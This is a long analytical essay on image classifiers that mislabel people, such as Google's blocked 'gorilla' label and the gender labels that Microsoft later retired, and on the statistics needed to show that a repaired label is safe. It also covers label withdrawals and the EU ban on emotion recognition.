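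Hiding the prompt would not by itself have corrected the underlying fault. The software must have connected this video with primates before offering more videos on that topic. With only the prompt hidden, any other feature that relied on that connection, such as the ranking of videos in people's feeds, could have kept using it without users seeing. Facebook does not appear to have published what its investigation found, and no report seems to have established whether the prompts came back.

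### The Nest camera: an error found before release

Google handled the same error differently in its Nest security camera. According to a former employee, staff found in testing that the camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company fixed the problem before the camera went on sale.

Blocking the label was hardly an option for these cameras, which sort what they see into people, animals, vehicles and packages. Dropping "animal" would have removed one of the four categories and left owners with no alert for a dog in the garden. A wrong label could also do practical harm, because an owner who gets an alert about an animal may not look, even if there is a stranger at the door.

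Google has not said publicly how it made the repair, but Grippi's *Ask a Techspert* (2021) describes the general methods the Nest team was using. Yoni Ben-Meshulam, an engineer on the team, said it had gathered larger and more varied sets of security-camera pictures and added millions of artificial ones, including 2.5 million synthetic cats. The engineers also added common-sense rules, such as that heads are attached to people. Ben-Meshulam said the team was still working on training data that covered different ages, genders and skin tones. The interview does not mention the fault found in testing.

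Ben-Meshulam also explained why a model built for Google Photos would do badly on a Nest camera. People take most of their photos with a handheld device, in decent light and with the subject in the middle. A security camera captures blurred figures at odd angles, and sometimes only an arm. For the same reason, the Nest repair was probably of little direct use to Photos, and it is not evidence that Google could have restored the gorilla label there.

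After the repair, the camera could still mistake people for animals. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* warns customers that the camera may mistake a person crawling on the ground for a pet, and suggests adjusting its view. Ben-Meshulam gave the example of a crawling child. "Fixed" must therefore have meant that the errors had become rare enough, or evenly enough spread, for Google to accept. Most parents will find the mistake funny if the camera makes it equally often with all crawling children, but if it happens more often with Black children, part of the original fault remains. Neither page gives figures that would show which is true.

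The Nest team had more time than the Photos team, and that alone made a repair easier. No screenshot was circulating, and Google could hold the product back until it was satisfied with the results.

The public knows of this case only because a former employee talked to a reporter. Companies may catch and repair many such errors before release without anyone hearing of them, in which case a list of public scandals makes blocking look more common than it is. A single recollection with no figures can't show how often companies make such repairs.

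### A photographer's grandmother and the label "dog"

In April 2025 the photographer William Damien searched his iPhone for "dog" to find pictures of his wife's late pet. The results included a portrait of his late grandmother, Anna, a Black woman from Ghana who had lived past 100. Damien writes in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* that he had edited the black-and-white picture to bring out her dark skin against a white shirt, and he suspects that this confused the software. She also has her eyes closed and a hand against her head.

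Hiding primates, whether by blocking the labels or leaving them out, did not stop Apple's software from mistaking a person for an animal. It only removed some of the animal labels the software could apply. Damien points out that "dog" is an insult too, but Apple could hardly drop one of the most useful words in photo search. Blocking a label is practical only when few people will miss it, so common labels stay available no matter how offensive they are on the wrong picture.

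Damien points out that the software got one image wrong in a library that contains many of Anna. The picture is unusual, and Kayser-Bril's white colleague had seen her own children labelled "Animal", so this case alone cannot show that skin colour caused the mistake. It's also impossible to tell whether the portrait would have come up for "gorilla" if Apple had offered that label.

Conditional suppression would be a poor remedy here. Hiding "gorilla" whenever a person may be in the picture removes few correct labels, because few people pose with gorillas. But people often pose with their dogs, so the same rule for "dog" would hide a large share of the photos that dog owners want to find. Engineers would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that checks whether the same part of the image looks like both a dog and a person.

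Damien asked for a simpler fix, a button to remove the portrait from the results for "dog" and an option to send it to Apple for training. Apple Photos gave him no way to mark the result as wrong, so the portrait would keep appearing unless he deleted it from his library. Flickr had let users delete wrong tags ten years earlier.

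## What it takes to show that a repaired label is safe

A company that wants to restore a label such as "gorilla" must show that wrong uses of the label have become rare among all the pictures its software will process. This is harder than removing a wrong label from one picture. The rarer the errors have to be, the more pictures the company has to test.

### The rule of three

Suppose engineers run a repaired classifier on *n* photos of people and it labels none of them "gorilla". The true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because the test may not have included the kind of photo that causes the mistake. If the results are independent, meaning that an error on one photo doesn't change the chance of an error on another, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

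The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test on n photos finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test on 3,000 photos with no errors therefore gives an upper bound of about one error in 1,000. One error in the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two errors raise it to about 6.3.

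Meta ran a test of this kind on its image model DINOv2. It added a simple classifier to the model and ran it on 2,955 pictures of faces, and the classifier gave none of them an animal label (*DINOv2*, 2023). By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate as high as one in 985.

### A worked example from Google Photos

Selier put uploads to Google Photos at more than 6 billion a day in 2024. Google has not published the share that shows people, so the figures below use an assumed share of a tenth, or 600 million photos a day.

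| True error rate | Errors per day | Error-free test photos needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 600,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 600 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 6 | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.6 | 3 billion |

Even at one error per billion photos of people, the app would apply the insulting label to someone about four times a week. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would require testing about 3 billion photos of people without an error.

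To pass reliably, the classifier also has to be much better than the standard. One with a true error rate of one in a billion would average three errors in 3 billion photos, so it would pass a zero-error test only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about one in 58 billion. Engineers could allow a few errors so that good classifiers fail less often, but the test would then need more photos, about 4.7 billion if one error is allowed.

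Three billion photos is a manageable number for Google, whose users upload that many pictures of people in five days at the assumed rate. Google could run the repaired classifier on them without showing users the results, and reviewers would need to look only at the photos it labelled "gorilla". If one upload in a million got the label, that would be 30,000 photos in five days, which a small team could check in a week or two.

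Privacy is the larger obstacle, since the reviewers would be looking at private photos. Selier told users that people would not review their personal data in Ask Photos, except in rare cases to address abuse or harm. Google would probably have to ask users for permission, and those who agreed might not be typical. Public photos avoid the privacy problem, but they tend to be better lit and more carefully chosen than the pictures people keep on their phones.

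### Clustered errors and separate groups

The rule of three assumes independent photos, but the photos in a collection are far from independent. If the 80 or more photos of Alciné's friend that Metz described had been in a test set, engineers would have learned little more from all of them than from the first few. Likewise, 80 correct results for another person would mostly show that the classifier works for that person.

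Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each person contributes *m* photos and the results for one person have correlation *ρ*, then *n* photos are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 80 photos per person and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 40.5, so 3 billion photos carry as much information as 74 million independent ones. The upper bound rises from one in a billion to about one in 25 million. In the extreme case, where the classifier is either always right or always wrong about a given person, only the number of people counts. A test for a rate of one in a billion would then need 3 billion people, more than a third of everyone alive.

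Researchers at Meta had the same problem with about 16,000 photos of household objects, which came from only 289 homes (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*). Photos from one home resemble each other, so the researchers scored each home first and then averaged those scores. They also compared regions instead of countries, because single countries had too few homes for meaningful margins of error.

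The face pictures in the DINOv2 test have this weakness too. They came from a collection with two videos of each participant where possible, one in bright light and one in dim light, so the nearly 3,000 pictures show only about 1,500 people. If the two pictures of each person always gave the same result, the upper bound would double to about one in 490.

A clean overall result can also hide a higher error rate for one group. If Black people, whom the label harms most, appear in a tenth of the test photos, a test of 3 billion photos includes only 300 million photos of them. That supports an upper bound of one error in 100 million for that group. A bound of one in a billion would take 3 billion photos of Black people, or 50 days of uploads instead of five. Each further condition that might matter, such as poor light or a partly hidden face, divides the sample again.

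Some models are much less accurate for their worst-served group than they are on average. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) measured how accurately recent models classified pictures from several collections of faces. On one collection, LLaVA-1.6 was right 44.8% of the time overall but only 32.7% for its worst group, while Gemma 3, a newer model from Google, scored 74.0% and 72.2%. LLaVA-1.6 had almost no gap on another collection, so a good result on one collection doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. These tests did not involve animal labels.

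### How researchers have measured the error

The best-known measurement is OpenAI's test of CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the model, describes how CLIP had to pick one label for each of 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces annotated with race, gender and age. Fourteen of the labels combined a race with a gender. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

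*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP chose a non-human label for 4.9% of the FairFace faces. The rate was 14.4% for Black faces, 7.6% for Indian faces, 5.5% for white faces and 0.0% for East Asian faces. But CLIP chose crime labels more often for white faces (24.9%) than for Black faces (16.4%). If FairFace's seven racial groups were about equal in size, some 1,400 of the faces were East Asian, and by the rule of three the true rate of non-human labels for that group could be as high as 0.2%.

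The researchers then added one more label, "child", because young people had received the offensive labels most often. Among children aged three to nine, the share with a non-human or crime label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. For ages 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and for people in their twenties it barely changed. The model was the same in both tests, and many children had received an insulting label in the first because the label set had no better one for them.

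A rate measured with 21 labels is therefore weak evidence of the rate in a photo app with a thousand. When a classifier must choose a single label, having more harmless labels to choose from should lower the rate. But Apple's classifier scores each label independently, so adding "child" to its list would not change the score for an animal label.

The rate also depends on which version of a model researchers test. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) repeated the exercise with a smaller version of CLIP and found a non-human label on 0.2% of Black faces, compared with the 14.4% that OpenAI had published. When the researchers adjusted the model to reduce gender bias, it applied fewer crime labels, but the non-human rate for Black faces quadrupled to 0.8%, which is still low.

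Goyal and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any image classifier, including those that do not accept free text. They sorted labels into types, including harmful non-human labels, such as "gorilla", "monkey", "slug" and "swine", and crime labels, of which "prison" was the only one. The test counted a classification as harmful if one of these labels was among the classifier's five best guesses with a confidence above a set threshold. The team used several thresholds because a mistake made with 2% confidence is easier to filter out than a confident one.

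Meta published rates from this test in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022). A conventional model, trained on the labelled photo collection ImageNet, gave harmful non-human labels to 6.0% of lighter-skinned women, 2.3% of darker-skinned women and about 2% of men of either skin tone. Meta's largest model, SEER, learned from a billion random Instagram pictures before the researchers taught it the labels. Its rate was at most 0.2% in each of these groups.

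The 6.0% figure is a reason not to guess in advance which group needs testing. It also shows a limit of the method, which counts "dog" and "gorilla" labels in the same category. The conventional model may have labeled many white women "dog" and still labeled more Black women than white women "gorilla", but the published totals don't show whether it did.

Some of the groups were very small, with only 62 pictures of people over 70. The 3.2% non-human rate for that group under a smaller version of SEER must therefore have come from two pictures. DINOv2 gave none of the 62 a non-human label, but that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

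| Source | Model | Non-human labels, darker-skinned or Black people | Non-human labels, lighter-skinned or white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | CLIP, large version | 14.4% | 5.5% |
| *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* | CLIP, smaller version | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* | Conventional ImageNet model | 2.0% to 2.3% | 1.8% to 6.0% |
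| *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* | SEER, largest version | 0% to 0.2% | 0% to 0.1% |
| *DINOv2* | DINOv2 | 0% | 0% |

The rows come from different pictures and label lists, so they don't form a ranking, but they suggest that by 2023 the better models made this mistake far less often than the 14.4% rate still widely quoted. *DataComp* (2023), which compared ways of choosing training data, likewise found that its best models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any subgroup.

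Still, 0.1% of 600 million daily photos is 600,000. None of these tests used enough photos to distinguish an error rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion.

Most of them also used close-up pictures of faces, which are easier to label than ordinary snapshots. Part of the ranking changed when Goyal and colleagues tested the models on about 44,000 more varied pictures of people. A model trained on unlabelled Instagram pictures applied far fewer harmful labels to the close-ups than a conventional ImageNet model did, but more to the varied pictures, so a company that compared the two only on close-ups would have chosen the one that did worse on varied pictures.

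### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test other things, because people now use vision models to describe and judge pictures as well as to label them. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on 1,505 faces with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Many of the questions, such as whether the person was a nurse or a doctor, could not be answered from the picture, so the right response was "Cannot tell".

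Llama 3.2 Vision guessed on 99.0% of the questions that tested whether a model would assign roles or make judgments without evidence, compared with 6.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 5.4% for a small open model called Ovis2.5. A company that checked only for equal treatment would have ranked Llama first, because it guessed about nearly everyone and so had the smallest difference between demographic groups, at 0.7 percentage points.

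*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) comes closer to testing for the original fault. It compares how well multilingual models match a face to phrases such as "photo of a Black man criminal" and "photo of a Black man animal". Both phrases are insults and the model has no harmless option, so the comparison measures which association is stronger but can't yield an error rate.

Conditional suppression relies on a second model to recognise people. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) tested several models on ambiguous faces, such as the ones people see in everyday objects. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Human" for nearly half of the faces that people saw as animals. Such an error would hide some correct gorilla labels, which is far less harmful than missing a person. The paper recommends adding blank or structureless images to the test to check whether a model is responding to a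 face or would answer "Human" anyway.

None of these studies reports how often a 2026 model labels people as apes. Newer models very likely make this error less often than the 2021 CLIP did, but a company that wanted to restore the label would have to measure the error rate of its own model.

### Why each new version needs a new test

A test result applies only to the version that engineers tested, because retraining can introduce new mistakes, as Yan and colleagues found.

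Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* how much the results can vary. They tested 14 open models built on CLIP's design, some trained on 400 million captioned web pictures and others on 2 billion. The test pictures showed 597 volunteers in identical grey T-shirts, with neutral expressions and even lighting. For each picture, the models had to choose either "human being" or one of the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's test.

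The extra training data raised the share of Black men whom the largest model labelled "criminal" from 12% to 77%, but lowered the share for one of the smaller models from 99% to 80%. Engineers could not have predicted the larger model's result from the smaller one's.

The ape labels behaved differently. Their scores were close to zero in every model, and the researchers report that these scores fell further as the data grew. They also write in one sentence that the models labelled the volunteers as animals, but the scores contradict this. A team that tested its new version only for "gorilla" would have approved a model that called most of the Black men criminals. The test therefore has to cover every label that could insult someone, including labels that caused no problems before.

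The choice of labels also affects these figures. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran OpenAI's own CLIP on the same 597 faces. It assigned an offensive label to nearly 87% of them, most often "suspicious person". In OpenAI's test the equivalent share was between 15% and 21%. One likely reason is that the only harmless label was "human being", which people seldom use to caption a portrait. The researchers acknowledge in the 2024 paper that replacing it with a synonym could reverse some results. Their comparison between versions is more reliable than any single percentage, because they used the same labels for both.

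Birhane and colleagues also fairly criticise OpenAI for checking a model trained on 400 million pictures with only 10,000. But the number of pictures users will upload is a better yardstick than the size of the training set, because the precision a company needs from its test depends on it. By the rule of three, the precision the test achieves depends on how many pictures it contains.

Engineers can save money by keeping a test set and running each new version of the model on it automatically. But the test becomes less informative once they have adjusted the model to fix the pictures that failed, because passing then shows mainly that the model handles those pictures. Goyal and colleagues warn that their own test would become unreliable if developers optimised for it.

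Blocking a label requires no new accuracy test. If the software never shows the word "gorilla", the model's error rate for gorillas doesn't affect what users see, so a new version can be much worse at recognizing them without anyone noticing. Engineers still have to confirm that the block covers each new feature, but they can do that with a few searches.

### Tiny Images: a collection too large to inspect

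Developers could also try to prevent the fault by inspecting the pictures and labels used to train a classifier. In 2020 a team at MIT decided that this was impractical for Tiny Images, which researchers had used for object recognition, and withdrew the dataset.

The decision to withdraw the collection followed an audit by Prabhu and Birhane, *Large image datasets* (2020), which lists it at 79 million pictures in about 76,000 categories. The category names came from WordNet, a large database of English words, and some were racist or misogynistic slurs. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that the auditors found pornographic pictures taken without consent. It quotes the reason for the withdrawal, which was that the collection was too large and the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were so small that people could find it hard to recognise what they showed.

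The small size of the pictures seems to have been a more serious problem than their number. At one second per picture, a person could look through 80 million of them in about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. That is a lot of work for a university team, but a large company could pay for it. Extra staff still could not have made out details that the pictures were too small to show.

Deleting the slurs from the list of categories would have been quick, much like blocking a label, but it would have left the offensive pictures filed under harmless words. Sampling would not have ruled them out. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen pictures had all been fine, the whole collection could still have contained up to 80,000 bad ones.

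Withdrawal also cost MIT little, because it had no paying customers for the data. The withdrawal was incomplete, because other researchers already had copies. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study that found researchers had used three withdrawn collections, including Tiny Images, hundreds of times in the months after their retraction.

### When the label is worth showing

No test can show that the error rate is zero, so a company has to decide what rate is low enough. One way is to show the label only if its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

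benefit > error rate × exposure × harm per error.

Exposure here means the number of photos of people that the classifier processes. Google gave much the same reason for its block but gave no figures.

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the 600 million photos a day assumed earlier. Suppose that users would make 20,000 successful searches for gorillas a day, that the error rate is one in a billion photos, and that one error does as much harm as 100,000 successful searches do good. If a successful search is worth one unit, the benefit is 20,000 units a day. The expected harm is 0.6 errors a day × 100,000 units, or 60,000 units a day, so the company should hide the label.

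| Change to the starting figures | Daily benefit | Expected daily harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 60,000 | Hide |
| Error rate of 1 in 10 billion | 20,000 | 6,000 | Show |
| One error is as bad as 10,000 searches are good | 20,000 | 6,000 | Show |
| A common word such as "monkey", with 1 million searches | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | Show |
| A second model stops nine errors in ten and hides a tenth of correct labels | 18,000 | 6,000 | Show |
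| Error rate of 1 in 10 million | 20,000 | 6,000,000 | Hide |

The rule favors repairing the label over disabling it if the repaired label's expected error rate is below one in 3 billion. Engineers would need 9 billion error-free photos to put the 95% upper bound below that rate. This is a stricter standard than the rule requires, because the upper bound is close to the worst plausible rate. If the engineers began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, their expected rate after *n* error-free photos would be about 1/*n*, compared with an upper bound of about 3/*n*, so 3 billion photos would be enough.

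A service with ten times as many users has ten times as many errors but also ten times as many useful searches, so the break-even rate stays the same. Size changes that rate only if it changes the harm of each error. It may well do so, since a mistake by Google is more likely to make news around the world than one by a small app.

The calculation so far treats the label as either on or off for everyone. In papers of 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, studied a more flexible arrangement, now called the reject option, in which the machine can decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for declining and *H* for a wrong answer, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/*H*.

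With *H* set to 100,000, photo software would show "gorilla" only on pictures where the label had less than a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong. A sharp picture of a gorilla behind a zoo fence might qualify, while a dark, blurred figure would not. Blocking the label is the extreme case, in which the software always abstains. Goyal and colleagues call a classifier that always abstains useless, which is true of a whole classifier, but users lose very little when the software abstains on one rare label among a thousand.

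Chow's rule does at least as well as a block if the software's probabilities are accurate. But they would have to be accurate at the level of one in 100,000, and checking that would take about 300,000 more photos that the software had scored as that safe, with no errors among them. Classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar pictures, which are the ones most likely to cause the insult.

Adding up benefit and harm in this way also raises a moral objection. The benefit goes to anyone with pictures of gorillas, but the harm falls mainly on Black people, and enough searches would justify any number of insults. A company could meet part of this objection by first setting a maximum error rate for each group, then weighing benefit against harm only for classifiers that meet it.

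The cost of the test also affects whether unblocking a label is worthwhile. Suppose a suitable test costs $1 million and the company replaces its model every 90 days. At 20,000 successful searches a day, each test allows 1.8 million searches, at about 56 cents each. Few users would pay that to find a picture of a gorilla, so the company might leave the label blocked even if the people approving the change risked nothing personally. For a word with 1 million searches a day, the same test would cost about one cent per search.

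## Gender and emotion labels in face analysis: improved, then withdrawn

Companies that sell face-analysis software repaired the gender label before any of them disabled it. In 2018 Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, reduced the errors their services made when labelling faces "male" or "female". Microsoft's service rarely mislabelled faces in the next public test, but the company withdrew the label in 2022.

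### Gender Shades and the repairs that followed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three services in April and May 2017. The two existing collections of test faces that the researchers examined were about 80% and 86% light-skinned, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The politicians came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where many members were women. A dermatologist rated each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the first three points as lighter skin and the last three as darker.

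| Error rate, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Microsoft's service had an average error rate of 6.3%, but it misclassified the gender of one in five darker-skinned women. An error rate of a third is very poor for a two-way choice, since random guessing would be wrong half the time. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may also have lacked some facial shapes and ways of presenting gender.

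Poor photographs don't fully explain the gap in error rates either. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and poses and included both skin types. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in these portraits, but it mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the findings became public. All three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and the much smaller Kairos.

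| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

Microsoft's classifier mislabelled about 56 darker-skinned women in 2017 and about four in 2018. The error rate for lighter-skinned men, which had been the lowest overall, did not rise at any of the three companies.

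Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in 2018 as the other three had before their repairs. This suggests that the publicity prompted the repairs. However, nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown whether they had improved.

Amazon rejected the result. According to VentureBeat, the company said that its own tests of a newer version had found "no difference" in accuracy between ethnic groups, and that the researchers had not made clear how confident the software had to be before they counted an answer. The technology think tank ITIF (2019) also complained that the results did not account for confidence scores.

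The complaint is partly justified. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the follow-up audit, but it counted only answers with a confidence above 99%. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so such a strict threshold would have left more of them without a label. Microsoft and Face++ did not give customers confidence scores for gender then.

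Biometric Update's *Amazon launches accuracy enhancements to face analysis features of Rekognition* describes a March 2019 update that made Rekognition's gender and emotion labels more accurate.

### What made the repair practical

Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women was high enough to measure with a small test. With about 270 of these women in the test, the margin of error was about five percentage points either way, which was small enough to show a fall to 1.5%. Microsoft could sell a gender label that was still wrong 1.5% of the time for this group, but no company would accept a racist insult at that rate. The acceptable error rate for the gorilla label is so much lower that testing it before restoring it could take billions of photos.

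The companies could also check their own progress. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but *Gender Shades* explained how to collect a similar set from parliaments' websites. Developers might tune their classifiers to the test, as with any test that is reused. Buolamwini and Gebru also expected higher error rates on pictures taken in less controlled conditions than official portraits.

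The companies had another reason to repair the gender labels, because customers were paying for a service that returned a gender for every face. Disabling them would have removed something those customers used, whereas few users of Google Photos would miss "gorilla". A company also could not drop only the label that caused trouble, because without "female" the service would have had to call each face "male" or return no gender.

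Microsoft and IBM credited broader training data for their improved gender labels, but IBM went on to build a collection of faces from Flickr photos that people had not uploaded for that purpose. Better gender labels also didn't mean better face recognition, which is the separate task of deciding whether two photos show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on that task and found false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

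### Google and Microsoft withdraw labels

Google did not offer a dedicated gender classifier when Buolamwini and Gebru ran their test, but Cloud Vision did label people "man" and "woman". Google stopped using these labels on 19 February 2020, explaining in its *Vision release notes* that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and citing its principle of avoiding unfair bias. It mentioned no error rate and announced no transition period, although it usually let customers keep an old model for about three months after replacing it.

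Google treated emotion labels differently. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2021), the company's top review panel held back new emotion-reading services in 2020, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Another committee blocked 13 planned labels, including "embarrassment" and "contentment", and put four existing ones (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise) under review. Google was considering replacing those four with descriptions of movements such as smiling and frowning.

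Google seems to have kept the four labels. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Mendeteksi wajah*, the Indonesian version of its face detection guide, still prints a likelihood for each. Google may have treated them differently from the 13 it blocked because customers had been able to use the four since 2015, while nobody yet depended on the 13.

Microsoft (2022) announced that its Face service would retire labels for emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup, on the principle that AI systems should be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve". New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023.

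Microsoft said it dropped the emotion label because of privacy concerns, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions" and the difficulty of generalising the link between expressions and feelings across regions, groups and uses. It also warned that customers could misuse any of the sensitive labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft did not cite accuracy as a reason for dropping gender. Its changelog lists a significant improvement to that label in May 2018, four years before the withdrawal.

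Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft would make an exception for accessibility and keep using the technology in apps such as Seeing AI, which describes objects to people with impaired vision. The company had therefore disabled the labels for its customers but kept the models that produced them.

The withdrawal was also narrower than the announcement. Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* now lists only emotion and gender as retired. The other five labels are "limited", and customers with a responsible use can request access by email. The same page still names emotion among the attributes the service can extract, a few lines above the retirement notice. Documentation can lag behind a product, so Google's sample code is imperfect evidence too.

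### Wrong answers and answers no photo can give

A company may disable a label because its model is often wrong, or because no image can establish the right answer. Better training data can fix the first problem but not the second.

Suppose 1,000 people look alike in every way a photo can show, and 990 are women and ten are men. The best possible classifier labels them all "woman". It is right 99% of the time and wrong about all ten men. More training data would help engineers estimate the 99-to-1 split more precisely, but it wouldn't remove the ten errors.

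In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tested face-analysis software on more than 2,000 pictures from Instagram. Biometric Update reports that the software got the gender of trans men wrong about 30% of the time and that of non-binary people wrong every time. Better data might reduce the error rate for trans men. The errors for non-binary people were inevitable because the software had only two labels, and adding a third would not help much, because a photo doesn't show whether someone is non-binary.

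The *Gender Shades* test could not have revealed this problem. Buolamwini and Gebru inferred each politician's gender from their name, title and appearance, so a service scored well by agreeing with how other people perceived the politician. They acknowledged that a binary label leaves out transgender identities, and found that none of the companies had explained whether its label meant gender identity or biological sex.

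Google's statement about appearance is too strong if it means that a face carries no information about gender, since Microsoft's repaired service matched the perceived gender of more than 99% of the politicians. The statement is fairer as a claim about individuals, because the software cannot identify the exceptions from a picture.

Microsoft's present policy follows this distinction more closely than its announcement did.

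| Label | What would settle the answer | Microsoft's policy now |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | The person's own account, if anything | Retired |
| Gender | The person's own account | Retired |
| Age | A date of birth, though a photo allows an estimate | Limited |
| Smile, facial hair, hair, makeup | Usually the photo | Limited |
| Glasses, blur, head pose | The photo | Generally available |

The fourth row needs another explanation, because a photo normally shows whether a man has a beard. That label was presumably limited to prevent misuse, such as an employer screening out bearded applicants. A photo also usually shows whether the label "gorilla" applies. The fault with that label lies in the classifier, and engineers could in principle repair it.

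Companies can sometimes turn an unverifiable label into one that a picture supports, as Google's idea of replacing "joy" with "smiling" would have done. Amazon kept its gender label but defined it narrowly, telling developers that it is a prediction from physical appearance and that they shouldn't use it to determine gender identity. Its example is a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the software might label "female". If the label means only "looks female", it is arguably correct. But the definition is in a developer's manual, and people who see the output in a finished product will read "female" in its ordinary sense.

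### The case for keeping the labels

Withdrawing these labels deprives blind people of information that sighted people get from looking at a photo. Software that describes a wedding photo as four "persons" leaves out the bride, the groom and the guests' smiles. Sighted people also misjudge gender and mood, but no one treats their mistakes as a reason to keep them from seeing faces.

Microsoft largely accepts this objection by making an exception for Seeing AI, but the exception fits poorly with the company's argument about emotion, since a face is no better a guide to feelings in Seeing AI than in any other program. The difference is in how people use the label. Microsoft decides how its own app words a description, and the listener often knows the people in the picture and can ask them. A customer of the general service could use the same label in a decision about a job or a loan without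 Microsoft knowing. The exception is therefore easier to defend on the grounds that misuse is less likely than on the grounds that the label can be accurate.

Auditors' needs are a weaker reason to keep the labels in products. Auditors have to know who belongs to each group to compare error rates between groups, and Buolamwini and Gebru argue that test sets need such labels for this reason. But in Buolamwini and Gebru's test, people assigned the labels. An auditor who relied on a gender classifier instead would carry its errors into the audit.

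The same difficulty affects the use that AWS recommends, which is to measure the share of women in a large group without identifying anyone. In a group of 500 darker-skinned women and 500 darker-skinned men, Amazon's 2018 software would have counted about 343 women, or 34% of the group. This assumes the 31.4% error rate that Raji and Buolamwini measured for darker-skinned women, and no errors for men. Errors cancel out only if about as many men as women are mislabelled. Amazon's later version may have come closer to the true share.

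When a company withdraws a label, outside auditors can no longer test it. They could measure Microsoft's improvement in gender classification because anyone could submit a photo of a face and see the label it received. Now that Microsoft has retired the gender label, they can't check whether the improvement lasted, even if Microsoft still uses the technology in its own apps.

### The European Union's ban on emotion recognition

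Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* lists exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban applies regardless of a system's accuracy, so a supplier cannot avoid it by repairing its classifier.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. According to Biometric Update's summary, detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. The law firm Stevens & Bolton adds that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, and that pain and tiredness do not count as emotions. Software that detects a lorry driver nodding off would therefore fall outside the ban.

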